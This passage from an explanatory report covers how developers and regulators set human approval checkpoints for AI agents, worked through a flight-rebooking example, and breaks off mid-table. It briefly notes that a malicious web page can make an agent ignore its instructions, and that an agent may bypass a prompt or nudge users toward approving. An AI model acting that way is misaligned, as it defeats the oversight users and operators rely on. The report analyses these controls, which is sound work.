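The evidence on authority is thinner because no rating question covered it. It comes from written answers about how people would want the AI system to do the task, which the researchers collected only from those who wanted at least some automation. One respondent wanted an agent to arrange appointments but ask for approval before confirming any. Only 8.8% of the 2,156 answers that could be categorised explicitly kept review, approval or a final decision for a person. This is weak evidence that people generally prefer to keep authority, though the share who do may be much higher, since people often don't mention a condition they take for granted.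 A direct question about which actions need approval would be more informative than another analysis of these answers.

An earlier survey of paid work, *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), collected ratings of 844 tasks from 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations and from 52 AI experts. Its Human Agency Scale runs in the opposite direction to Feng and colleagues' levels. At H1 the agent handles the task alone, at H3 the person and the agent are equal partners, and at H5 the agent can't function without continuous human involvement. Workers rated only tasks they knew, after a spoken interview about their jobs and their views on AI.

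The workers and the experts chose the same level for 26.9% of tasks. The workers chose a higher level of human agency than the experts for 47.5% of tasks and a lower one for about a quarter. Equal partnership was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. The experts placed 16 occupations, including travel agents, mainly at H1.

Shao and colleagues interpret the difference as workers wanting more human agency than is technically necessary. But they asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", not how much they wanted. Wheeler and colleagues worded their collaboration question in much the same way. Some of the gap may therefore be a disagreement between workers and experts about what agents can do. The experts also did not fully agree with one another on the scale, scoring 0.511 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0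 is what chance would produce.

A separate question asked workers how much they wanted an AI system to do each task for them. The average answer was favourable for 46.1% of tasks, and the most common reason was that it would free time for more valuable work. Workers' answers correlated only weakly (0.17) with the experts' ratings of what AI could automate. A developer who automates whatever an agent does best will therefore often automate work that people would rather keep doing themselves.

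Both surveys record what people say about agents, which may differ from what they do with them. Wheeler and colleagues' respondents judged imaginary agents whose successes and failures they had never experienced, and 88.2% considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI. The experts' ratings in Shao and colleagues' survey are probably too cautious, because agents have improved so much since data collection ended in May 2025. Shao and colleagues also warn that workers may have held back for fear of job loss or surveillance.

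Better surveys would still leave out some of the people affected. A traveller's answer about how much of the trip she would hand over to an agent is good evidence of the risk she will accept with her own $300, but much weaker evidence of how carefully the agent should check a message to the organiser, who has to deal with the mistake if the arrival time is wrong.

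## Setting the level of involvement before release

A level describes a whole agent, but a developer has to decide which particular actions the agent may take alone. The developer can make most of these decisions before release, in five steps:

1. List everything the agent could do with its tools, including actions the task doesn't need.
2. Rate each action for how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, whom it would affect besides the user, and how likely the agent is to get it wrong.
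3. Remove any tools and data that the agent can do without.
4. Decide whether the agent may take each remaining action freely, needs approval for it, or may not take it at all.
5. Release the agent to a few users under strict rules, and relax a rule only when the results meet a standard chosen in advance.

### The trip, action by action

The table applies this to the trip. The ratings are guesses, which a developer would replace with results from trial runs.

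| Action | Harm from a mistake | Can anyone undo it? | Effect on third parties | Likelihood of error | Rule at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the mail | The agent sees private messages | No | It sees the senders' messages too | Low | Free, but only for mail from the airline and the organiser |
| Compare fares | The user gets a poor shortlist | Yes | None | Medium | Free |
| Buy the new ticket | The user pays for a flight that doesn't suit her | Sometimes, for a fee | None | Medium | Approval, with a price limit |
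| Cancel the old ticket | The user loses $300 | No | None | Low | Approval, and only after the airline confirms the new ticket |
| Write to the organiser | The organiser moves the talk to the wrong day | No | High | Medium | Approval of the exact wording |
| Cancel other bookings or delete mail | The user loses another trip or her records | Often not | Possible | Low | Prohibited |

The developer has to start the list from what the agent's tools can do, because an agent that can log in to the airline's website can cancel any booking in the account. Listing only the steps of a sensible plan would leave out the last row. Prohibiting the actions in that row takes nothing away from the user, because the trip doesn't require them.

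The cancellation needs approval even though a mistake is unlikely. Before release, the likelihood of error is the rating the developer knows least about, but the developer can tell from the fare conditions that the ticket is non-refundable. If the agent cancels first and the purchase then fails, the user has no flight. Making the agent wait for the airline to confirm the purchase before cancelling prevents this without an extra prompt.

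Paying people to approve an agent's actions can be expensive. In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, published in The Business Times, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, compared with 20 to 25% for the language model's usage charges. Pan wants banks to be able to explain what risk each checkpoint controls, but accepts that some checkpoints may be necessary for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes. Whether one more question is worth asking also depends on what the agent has learned by then, which a formula applied during the task can take into account.

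### Limits the agent cannot talk its way past

A developer can write "never cancel another booking" in the agent's instructions, or build a cancellation tool that accepts only one booking number. The tool is much safer, because a model may misread an instruction, or a malicious web page may cause it to ignore one. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), official guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), also recommends fixed limits over prompts wherever possible. IMDA applies this to human approval in a case study of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. It advises organisations to enforce approval through the surrounding system, since an agent may bypass or "forget" a prompt.

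Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses strict limits of this kind for an agent that runs its payroll. According to IMDA, before each monthly run the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and how much it may transfer. Secure hardware blocks any action outside those terms. The agent never receives salaries or bank details, so nobody can trick it into revealing them.

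Limits also reduce the damage when a person approves something by mistake. If the trip agent can spend at most $500, a careless approval costs the user no more than that. The developer should therefore rate the actions again after setting the limits, as some may no longer need an approval prompt.

Dayos, which sells automation software, rated actions in a similar way before an agent started handling its internal IT requests. IMDA reports that the company scored each type of request for severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests alone, such as password resets. For another 30%, including faulty connections between systems, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

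The question about realistic review is a good addition, because approval by someone who can't judge the action gives little protection. The reversibility ratings are less convincing. Dayos counts everything the agent does alone as fully reversible and has a reviewer audit a sample every two weeks. But the agent also handles requests for access. If it grants access by mistake, an administrator can withdraw it, but the recipient will still know whatever they read in the meantime.

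### Widening permission on evidence

IMDA recommends a gradual rollout, which an organisation can control by limiting who uses the agent, which tools it has and which systems it can reach. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, applied all three limits when it introduced two programming agents in October 2025. Only its own staff could use them, only for lower-risk systems, and the agents could not connect to external tools through MCP, a common standard for such connections. The second phase extends access to other agencies and then to contractors. IMDA describes lessons from the first phase, such as that running some commands in an isolated environment reduced the number of approvals, but gives no error rate that the agents had to meet before the second phase.

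A numerical standard would make it harder to move on too early. By the same reasoning as for AutoGen's trial runs, a developer who sees n runs without an error can be 95% confident that the average loss per trip on a $300 ticket is below about $900/n. A developer who will accept an average loss of $1 therefore needs about 900 correct cancellations in a row before dropping the prompt.

A cancellation is correct if the user wanted it, but users may approve cancellations they don't want. Users who approve everything would produce 900 approvals however badly the agent performed. The developer could instead ask users after the trip whether they had wanted the cancellation, or have someone examine a random sample in detail. Neither method would reliably reveal mistakes in messages to the organiser, who may reschedule a talk without telling the user how much trouble it caused. This is a reason to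 keep asking users to approve messages for longer than cancellations.

The evidence also goes out of date. IMDA recommends a new review after changes such as a model update, a modified tool or a drop in performance. A developer who replaces the model after 900 good cancellations can't assume that the new model is as reliable, and might restore the prompt until the new model has its own record.

### Risk tiers for whole agents

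A company with hundreds of agents may want a quick way to decide which to scrutinize most. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) propose one in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, which rates the whole agent instead of its separate actions. An assessor scores each agent from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk) on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility, data sensitivity and action authority, which is the power to change things or execute transactions.

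A single score of 3 puts the agent in Tier 3, as does a design in which the user only observes. Tier 3 agents need rigorous controls such as outside validation, continuous monitoring and reporting to regulators, and the company's board may have to approve them. An agent whose highest score is 2 belongs in Tier 2, with controls such as an off switch and enhanced monitoring. Tier 1 requires a score of 1 on every dimension. Liu and colleagues also use an average score of 1.5 as a boundary between the two lower tiers, but the average never affects the result, because any agent with a 2 is already in Tier 2 and an agent with only 1s averages exactly 1.

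The trip agent meets at least three of these criteria, each of which puts it in Tier 3, because it executes transactions, uses another company's systems and takes irreversible steps. Yet Liu and colleagues give their own example of a transaction agent a 1 on all three of those dimensions and place it in Tier 2. They describe such agents as executing purchases and payments, but a 1 for action authority is meant for agents that only read or advise. They acknowledge that scoring is subjective, and since they depart this far from their own definitions, two companies could easily put the same agent in different tiers.

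Liu and colleagues anticipate the objection that the Tier 3 rule is too restrictive and could discourage useful products. They reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. This is a good principle, since fifty harmless fare searches don't make the cancellation safer. But applying it to a whole agent puts a $300 errand in the same tier as a surgical robot. Four of their seven examples are in Tier 3 and none is in Tier 1. Even a tool that only suggests code to a programmer is in Tier 2. Rating each action separately keeps the principle but leaves the searches unrestricted. It also shows the developer where to put the prompts, which a single tier for the whole agent can't do.

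### Autonomy certificates

Developers may rate their own agents too generously, because prompting users makes a product less convenient. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue autonomy certificates, digital documents that state the highest of their five levels at which an agent may operate. The body could be a government agency, a non-profit or a company.

The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent never operates above a given level. The certifying body would then run its own private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for changes. The certificate would cover only one combination of model, instructions, tools and environment. A developer who gave the trip agent a tool for booking hotels would need to renew the certificate, though Feng and colleagues suggest a faster procedure for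 minor changes.

Other developers and agents could use the certificate to help them judge an agent they are dealing with. For example, a company that connects its booking system to customers' agents might accept cancellations only from agents certified at level 4 or below, whose users are supposed to approve consequential actions.

The certificate would give that company less assurance than it appears to. Because the user can be another AI system, a level 4 agent might get all its approvals from a model. Feng and colleagues also point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to complete a dangerous task poses similar risks to one that needs no approval. And a level doesn't specify which actions require approval. A certificate would be easier to test and more useful to the airline if it listed those actions, for example "asks a person before cancelling any non-refundable booking".

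### Singapore's approval checkpoints

Singapore has gone furthest in turning this kind of procedure into official advice for organisations. IMDA published its framework in January 2026 and an expanded version in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), presents the framework as guidance for organisations that build their own agents and for those that buy them.

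The framework's checkpoints for human approval include irreversible actions, and IMDA gives permanently deleting data, making payments and sending communications as examples. The message to the organiser therefore needs approval whether or not anyone considers it high-stakes. Taken literally, the framework would also require approval for every routine email. An organisation could avoid that by letting the agent acknowledge messages with fixed wording and having a person approve anything that makes a promise or states a new fact.

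The framework also covers what approvers see. A request should be short and make the risk clear, instead of presenting a long log. For a complicated plan, letting the person edit it may be better than offering only yes or no. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require a written reason before the person approves or refuses. On the trip, a useful prompt would state that the old ticket is non-refundable and that the airline has confirmed the new one.

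Tencent's programming agent CodeBuddy, one of IMDA's examples, varies how long an approval lasts by type of action. It can read files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a type of command can be permanent for a project. CodeBuddy can ask again if a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious. Long-lasting permissions spare users many prompts, but they rely on the software to detect when a command similar to an approved one is dangerous.

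IMDA's January text recommended regular audits of human oversight but didn't specify what to measure. The May version suggests tracking how often people reject or modify the agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate, like Claude Code's 97% approval rate, doesn't prove that people are careless, so an organisation needs to compare it with the number of mistakes an independent check finds. The May version also recommends that systems refuse an action by default if the human supervisor can't be reached.

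### A checkpoint before every financial action

A list of permissions has no effect unless something enforces it while the agent is working. In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a proposal for such enforcement. Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, or SAFR, places a checkpoint between each decision an agent makes and its execution. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) explains that no action should go ahead until the agent has declared it and the system has authorised and assessed it. The system also keeps records so people can investigate and correct a bad outcome.

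In the trip example, the agent would declare that it intended to cancel a particular booking at a cost of $300. The checkpoint would compare this with what the user had authorised, then allow the cancellation, block it or refer it to her. This would help with actions that the developer forgot to list, as long as the checkpoint stops anything it doesn't recognise.

The checkpoint comes before every action, but a person doesn't have to review each one. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) reports that firms have applied SAFR to payments, where agents carry out routine transactions within limits set beforehand. Other uses include reviewing documents for wealth management and drafting material for clients. SAFR is also intended for more consequential actions, such as submitting trading orders and approving credit applications (Fintech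 News Singapore).

MAS developed the framework with banks and financial technology companies. Baker McKenzie stresses that it is not regulatory guidance or a statement of what supervisors expect, so a bank can ignore it without breaking a rule.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include systems used for hiring or credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices. The provider (roughly, the developer) must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, but Article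 14 doesn't generally require someone to approve each action.

Article 26 separately requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It does not cover someone who uses an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes.

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the listed high-risk uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. On that timetable, Article 14 doesn't yet bind anyone.

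Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 25 May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article binds the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the personal data. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

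Both laws are relevant to an agent that screens job applicants. IMDA describes one, made by the recruitment software company X0PA, that scores and ranks candidates but leaves shortlisting and final selection to people. In Europe, leaving those steps to people might not be enough to avoid Article 22. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, a recruiter who almost always follows the agent's ranking may not count as making the decision.

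The laws give the user much less protection in the case of the trip. The AI Act does not list rebooking a flight as a high-risk use. Even if a court treated the cancellation as an automated decision about the user, her contract or consent might permit it. She could then ask for human intervention, but she would already have lost the $300.

### Whether people can do the overseeing

Lawmakers who require human oversight of AI systems assume that people are capable of it. Ben Green, a researcher in technology policy, challenged this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies on government algorithms, such as those that inform decisions about bail or welfare benefits. Some restricted fully automated decisions, while others required officials to keep discretion or to be meaningfully involved. The research Green reviewed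 suggested that people usually can't do what such policies require, because they follow bad advice, override good advice and often can't tell the difference.

On this view, an oversight rule can do harm by making a flawed system look safe. An agency can cite an official's final say to justify adopting an algorithm it would otherwise have had to reject. If the algorithm then causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. The same could happen with AI agents. A company might give its agent broad access to customers' accounts, add approval prompts, and point to the prompts whenever something goes wrong.

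Developers can test oversight before release, just as they test the agent. They could show ordinary users approval prompts, some for actions that are plainly wrong, and measure the catch rate, which is the share of wrong actions that users stop. The test would need many wrong actions to give a precise estimate. If users stopped 6 out of 10, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, while 60 out of 100 would narrow the range to about 50% to 70%. The conditions also have to be realistic, because users who know they are being tested, or who see a wrong action every few minutes, will probably be more alert than someone who sees one a year. Experiments on approval have already measured some catch rates, and the results give little reason to assume that a new prompt will work.

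Green would accept much of this reply. He proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan before the agency adopts it. Testing therefore addresses the complaint that oversight rules rest on an untested assumption, but it addresses the complaint about legitimacy only if the developer has to act on a bad result. If users catch only half of the wrong cancellations, the developer should narrow the tool or prohibit the action rather than just publish the figure and keep the prompt.

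IMDA's framework recommends testing before release whether the agent asks for approval when it should. But it leaves most of the checking of human approvers until the agent is in use, through audits of their rejections and response times. An organisation would then learn that its approvers were inattentive only after they had approved some irreversible mistakes.

Green's argument concerns governments, whose decisions people often can't refuse. A traveller chooses to use an agent and can stop, so weak oversight of her own ticket is less troubling. The organiser doesn't have that choice and is in much the same position as someone subject to a government algorithm, though with far less at stake.

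### Regulating the interface

A regulator that wants a more concrete requirement than "effective oversight" could specify what users must be able to see and click. Some laws already do this, for example by requiring a simple way to unsubscribe from marketing emails. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 publicly available agent systems and identified six features that a law could require.

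| Feature | What the user could do | Why it might not help |
|---|---|---|
| Visible reasoning, plans and actions | Follow what the agent is doing and why | The reasoning on the screen may not be what produced the action |
| Interruption and takeover | Stop the agent or finish the task herself | The agent may be halfway through an action |
| Watch mode | Supervise the agent directly on sensitive sites, while it collects less information | She may not pay attention |
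| Custom rules | Choose which actions need her approval | The agent may misread a vague rule or nudge her towards approving |
| Editable memory | Correct or delete what the agent has recorded about her | The developer may hide the controls deep in a menu |
| Sandbox status | See whether the agent's isolated environment is still secure | A poor measure may show a broken sandbox as healthy |

Feng, Kim and colleagues advise regulators to start with features that developers have little commercial reason to provide. Many agents already show their reasoning because users like to see it, but few report the state of the sandbox. The researchers still see a case for requiring the popular features, since a developer might otherwise remove them for convenience or under pressure from competitors.

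The study catalogues designs but doesn't test whether any of them leads to better decisions. Green's objection applies here too, because a company could install all six features and still have users who approve everything. Feng, Kim and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend that regulators study the effects on users. They also want rules for agents to draw on experience with "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices they didn't intend.

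That experience suggests regulating small design details. In AutoGen, pressing Enter to "skip" a question can run the code, and in Claude Code, a shortcut that normally changes the mode can approve a plan. A rule could require that the control for approving an irreversible action do nothing else and state what will happen, for example "Cancel flight and lose $300". Feng, Kim and colleagues suggest that the organisations that already test AI systems before release also check such requirements. To check this one, they could ask people immediately after an approval what they had agreed to, and fail any design if many couldn't answer.

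## Deciding during a task when to ask the user

A developer can require approval for every cancellation before releasing an agent, but can't know that a particular user's mailbox will contain two bookings for the same week. When the agent finds them, it has to guess which one the user means to cancel, ask, or leave both alone. Most methods for deciding compare the expected harm from a mistake with the burden of a question on the user.

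### Horvitz's two thresholds

Horvitz worked out the basic rule for LookOut, a 1999 scheduling program. Suppose the trip agent is deciding whether to cancel the old ticket, and the user may or may not want that. Horvitz gave each combination of the agent's choice and the user's wish a utility from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The table uses made-up utilities for the trip.

| | She wants to cancel | She wants to keep the ticket |
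|---|---|---|
| Agent cancels | 1 | 0 |
| Agent does nothing | 0.8 | 1 |
| Agent asks | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Doing nothing scores 0.8 when she wants the cancellation, because she can still cancel the ticket herself. Asking scores 0.95 either way, because she gets what she wants but has to answer a question.

Let g be the probability that she wants the cancellation, and leave asking aside for a moment. Compared with doing nothing, cancelling gains B = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 if she wants it and loses H = 1 − 0 = 1 if she doesn't. Cancelling is therefore better when gB > (1 − g)H, which rearranges to:

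g > H / (H + B)

With these numbers the threshold is 1/1.2, or about 83%. It is high because a wrong cancellation is five times as bad as a missed one.

Adding the option to ask replaces this threshold with two. The expected utility of doing nothing is 0.8g + (1 − g), or 1 − 0.2g, so asking is better than doing nothing once g exceeds 25%. The expected utility of cancelling is g, so asking is better than cancelling until g reaches 95%. The agent should do nothing below 25%, ask between 25% and 95%, and cancel without asking above 95%.

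The more a question bothers the user, the narrower the range in which the agent should ask. If she is about to give a talk and asking scores only 0.85, the range is only 75% to 85%. If asking scores less than 0.83, the agent should never ask. Horvitz also expected the other utilities to change with the situation. A user in a hurry loses more when the agent fails to do something she wants, so the threshold for acting is lower. An unwanted action is worse when she is concentrating on something else.

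LookOut estimated g with a text classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling. Users could change the utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz pointed out that a threshold chosen by hand still implies a judgment about utilities. For example, if an agent can only act or do nothing, a user who tells it to act when g is above 95% implies that an unwanted action is 19 times as bad as a missed one.

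LookOut could also do part of the job. If it couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it showed the user the most likely week instead of guessing the day. An unsure trip agent could fill in the cancellation form and leave the user to submit it. If the user didn't respond to a question, LookOut waited for a time that depended on g and then withdrew the offer, treating silence as a no. That is safer than AutoGen's rule that an empty answer runs the code.

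### When the user may miss the mistake

Horvitz's rule works well when the user knows the answer, as she does when LookOut asks whether she wants an appointment. An approval prompt is harder to answer correctly because she has to notice when something is wrong with the agent's proposal, so the prompt's value depends on how often she catches such problems.

Let p be the chance that the action is harmful, L the loss if it is, q the catch rate and c the cost of asking. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is pL. If it asks, the user stops a share q of the harmful actions, which leaves an expected loss of p(1 − q)L plus the cost c. Asking is cheaper when c + p(1 − q)L < pL, which simplifies to:

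pqL > c

Suppose 1% of cancellations are wrong, each wrong one loses $300, and asking the user to approve a cancellation takes 50 cents' worth of their time. A user who caught every mistake would prevent an average loss of 0.01 × $300 = $3.00 per prompt, so asking would be worthwhile. In one experiment on approving agents' actions, however, people had a catch rate of 13.6%. At that rate, a prompt prevents an average loss of only $0.41, which is less than it costs. To break even, users would have to catch 16.7% of the wrong cancellations.

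Users also refuse actions that they would have wanted. Let w be the share of good actions that the user wrongly refuses and R the loss from each refusal. Asking then pays when:

pqL > c + (1 − p)wR

Suppose the user refuses 2% of good cancellations, and each refusal costs her $20 in extra work. That adds about $0.40 to the average cost of a prompt and raises the break-even catch rate to about 30%.

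| Catch rate | Loss prevented per prompt | Net of the question | Net of the question and wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $3.00 | +$2.50 | +$2.10 |
| 50% | $1.50 | +$1.00 | +$0.60 |
| 13.6% | $0.41 | −$0.09 | −$0.49 |

Even a low rate of wrongful refusal does a lot of harm because 99 of every 100 cancellations are good. If advice to be more suspicious leads a user to refuse more actions without getting better at telling good from bad, the user will stop a few more mistakes. But the extra refusals will do more harm than those mistakes would have, given the harm assumed for each.

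The agent shouldn't cancel the ticket on its own just because asking the user isn't worthwhile. The formula only compares asking with acting, and acting without asking still has an expected loss of $3.00. If the cancellation is worth less than that to the user, the agent should not cancel the ticket. The developer can also try to raise the catch rate by making the prompt clearer.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent rule for deciding whether a person should check a value that software has read from a document. Instead of a catch rate, it uses the error rate after review, which also counts mistakes that reviewers introduce. If review doesn't lower the error rate, it isn't worth doing, even if it is free. The rule also implies that no single confidence threshold suits every field, since a wrong digit in a payment costs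 more than one in a reference number.

These formulas treat each action separately, but one mistake can cause others. If the agent misreads the conference dates, it will choose the wrong flight and send the organiser the wrong arrival time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by making the expected harm of an unreviewed action rise with the share of actions that nobody reviews. If a is that share, h the basic harm per action, c the cost of a review and β the rate at which errors spread, the average cost per action is (1 − a)c + ah(1 + βa).

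Without spreading, a developer should review everything if the basic harm, h, is greater than the cost of review, c, and nothing if h is smaller. With spreading, it can be best to review some actions even when h is smaller than c. The best share to leave unreviewed is (c − h)/(2βh), as long as that lies between 0 and 1. In the book's example, h is a third of c, and it is best to review about a fifth of actions. The model assumes perfect reviewers and similar actions, so the developer can't use it to choose which fifth to review. On the trip, the date is a good candidate because so much depends on it.

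### What a question is worth

Besides asking for approval, an agent can ask for facts or preferences, and then it has to choose between many possible questions. Decision theorists compare questions by their value of information, which is how much better the agent can expect its decision to be once it has the answer.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this into a procedure for language models:

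1. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability.
2. It finds the action with the highest expected utility on those probabilities.
3. For each question, it predicts the possible answers, updates its probabilities after each one and finds the best action again.
4. The value of the question is the average utility of those later choices minus the utility of the best choice now. The agent asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the cost of asking, and otherwise acts.

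Suppose the agent finds two $300 bookings and estimates an 80% chance that the user means the first. If it cancels that one, the expected loss is 0.2 × 300 = $60. Asking which booking she means would remove that loss, so the question is worth $60.

Now suppose the agent considers asking whether she booked through her employer. A yes would raise the probability of the first booking to 90%, and a no would lower it to 70%. The agent would cancel the first booking either way, so the question has no value. A method that measures only how much an answer reduces uncertainty would still give it a positive value.

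Dong and colleagues tested the procedure with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing animals, diagnosing diseases, recommending flights and shopping online. The animal game and the diagnosis task had the same penalty for each question, but a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. In the diagnosis task, the agent kept asking questions for several rounds after a method with a fixed confidence threshold had stopped.

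Across different penalties per question, the procedure matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives separately for each condition. Its largest advantage was 1.36 points. It did worse in one series of tests when the penalty was very high, scoring −0.96 at the highest penalty, whereas an agent that asked nothing would have scored 0. An agent that overestimates the value of its questions does the most harm when the user is busiest, because each question then carries the largest penalty.

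The agents chose from prepared questions with a fixed set of answers, so the tests don't show whether the procedure works when a model has to write good questions itself. Dong and colleagues also applied the same penalty to every question, though a person would probably find the tenth question in a row more annoying than the first.

### Several agents and one person

A person who uses several agents may receive several questions at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this as a queue. Each agent lacks one piece of information, which it may be able to find in existing records. In each period it can search, do other parts of its task or wait, and it can submit a question at any point. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. If an agent finds the information before the person answers, it withdraws its question.

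An agent with other work to do may need to ask the user sooner. Suppose the trip agent doesn't know the latest time the user can leave home. If it still has fares to compare, it can send the question and compare them while it waits. If it has nothing else to do, it may be better off searching her calendar first. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, adding one unit of other work raised the chance that the person had to answer from 50% to 75%, and asking early was still the better plan. A company that judges agents by how rarely they ask would rate this agent lower even though it planned well.

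Scoring each question separately can't give the best order for answering them, because the order of two questions can depend on a third. Suppose task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer itself. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has only a 10% chance. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A first. Now add task C, which is even less urgent but which only the person can resolve. The person should now answer B first while A's agent searches, because that search will probably succeed and leave the person free for C.

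Wang and colleagues' solution estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other and adds that delay to the cost of asking. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its total cost was on average 0.07% above the lowest possible, and 18% to 31% lower than that of three simple rules, such as always asking. When the estimates of the person's availability or the chance of a successful search were wrong, its cost was still less than 1% above the lowest possible on average, though the worst case reached about 10%.

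They also tried it with language-model agents that chose suppliers. When searching was expensive, it saved an average of 11.2% compared with a version that ignored the queue if the person was rarely available, but nothing if the person was always available. Each setting had only ten sets of tasks, and the saving behind the 11.2% average varied a great deal between them. The model assumes that every answer is correct and that agents never act on a guess, so it is more relevant to requests for facts than to approval prompts.

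The person's attention may also flag as questions accumulate, making their answers worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches everything up to a certain number of reviews. After that, the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. The simulation used a set of 125 actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge, and the reviewer received those that an automatic check rated risky enough.

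| Reviews before tiring | Best share to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed when the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action to the reviewer was therefore less safe than sending about two-thirds of them. Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumption that the reviewer gets tired and isn't evidence about real people. The exact shares also depend on how well the automatic check separates safe actions from dangerous ones, and here it separated them badly.

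The simulation does show that pqL > c leaves out a prompt's effect on later reviews. If one needless prompt lowers the catch rate by two points for a later $300 cancellation, the extra expected loss is only 0.02 × 0.01 × 300 = $0.06. But if the same tired employee reviews 50 such cancellations, the extra loss comes to $3.00, as much as a perfect review of one cancellation saves. A company can measure the decline in the catch rate instead of assuming it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends limiting how many requests each reviewer handles and mixing known bad actions into the queue to see how many the reviewer catches.

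### Interruption budgets

A simpler way to protect the user's attention is to limit how many questions the agent may ask. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models with limits of one to three questions. The agents handled customer-service and shopping tasks for simulated users, who revealed their preferences only when asked.

Zhang and colleagues measured the burden on the user with an attention cost. Each question adds one unit, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it is avoidable. For example, asking a customer to confirm their only order is avoidable, but asking whether they would accept a particular replacement isn't. When two conversations had the same number of questions, human annotators who saw a difference judged the one with the higher attention cost more tiring 75% of the time.

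| Budget | Reduction in attention cost | Fall in task score, from 49.4 | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 question | 73% | 7.1 points | 49% |
| 2 questions | 52% | 4.0 points | 71% |
| 3 questions | 36% | 2.8 points | 80% |

With a limit on questions, the agents kept 86% to 94% of the score they earned with unlimited questions, but they could earn much of that score without asking anything. Limiting them to one question removed about half of the gain from asking. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a three-question limit is better than no limit for users who would give up more than about two points of task score to avoid one unit of attention cost.

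A strict limit worked better than telling the models to ask sparingly, which reduced the demand on the user's attention by only 16%. Checking each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers reduced that demand by another 13% under the same limit, with little loss of score. The number of questions was a poor guide to their usefulness. On telephone-support tasks without a limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9.

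The study also included a value-of-information method, which didn't reduce the demand on users' attention and, under a budget, chose less valuable questions than the models chose by themselves. The apparent conflict with Dong and colleagues' results may arise because Zhang and colleagues' version weighed the burden of a question against how much it would reveal about the user's needs, rather than how much it would improve the final choice. It could therefore approve the question about the employer, even though the answer wouldn't change the choice. The result is good evidence against this simplified version, but weaker evidence against the original method.

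Confirmations required by a company's rules didn't count towards the budget. The same exception makes sense for the trip. A developer could allow two questions about flight times and seats, and still require approval for the $300 cancellation after the agent has used both. Otherwise, an agent that used its last question on the window seat couldn't ask before cancelling the ticket.

### Execute, ask or refuse

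Some actions are wrong whatever the user answers, so an agent needs to be able to refuse as well as ask. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small model to review each action an agent proposes and choose between executing it, asking the user and refusing. They wrote fourteen patterns to guide the choice.

| Decision | Patterns |
|---|---|
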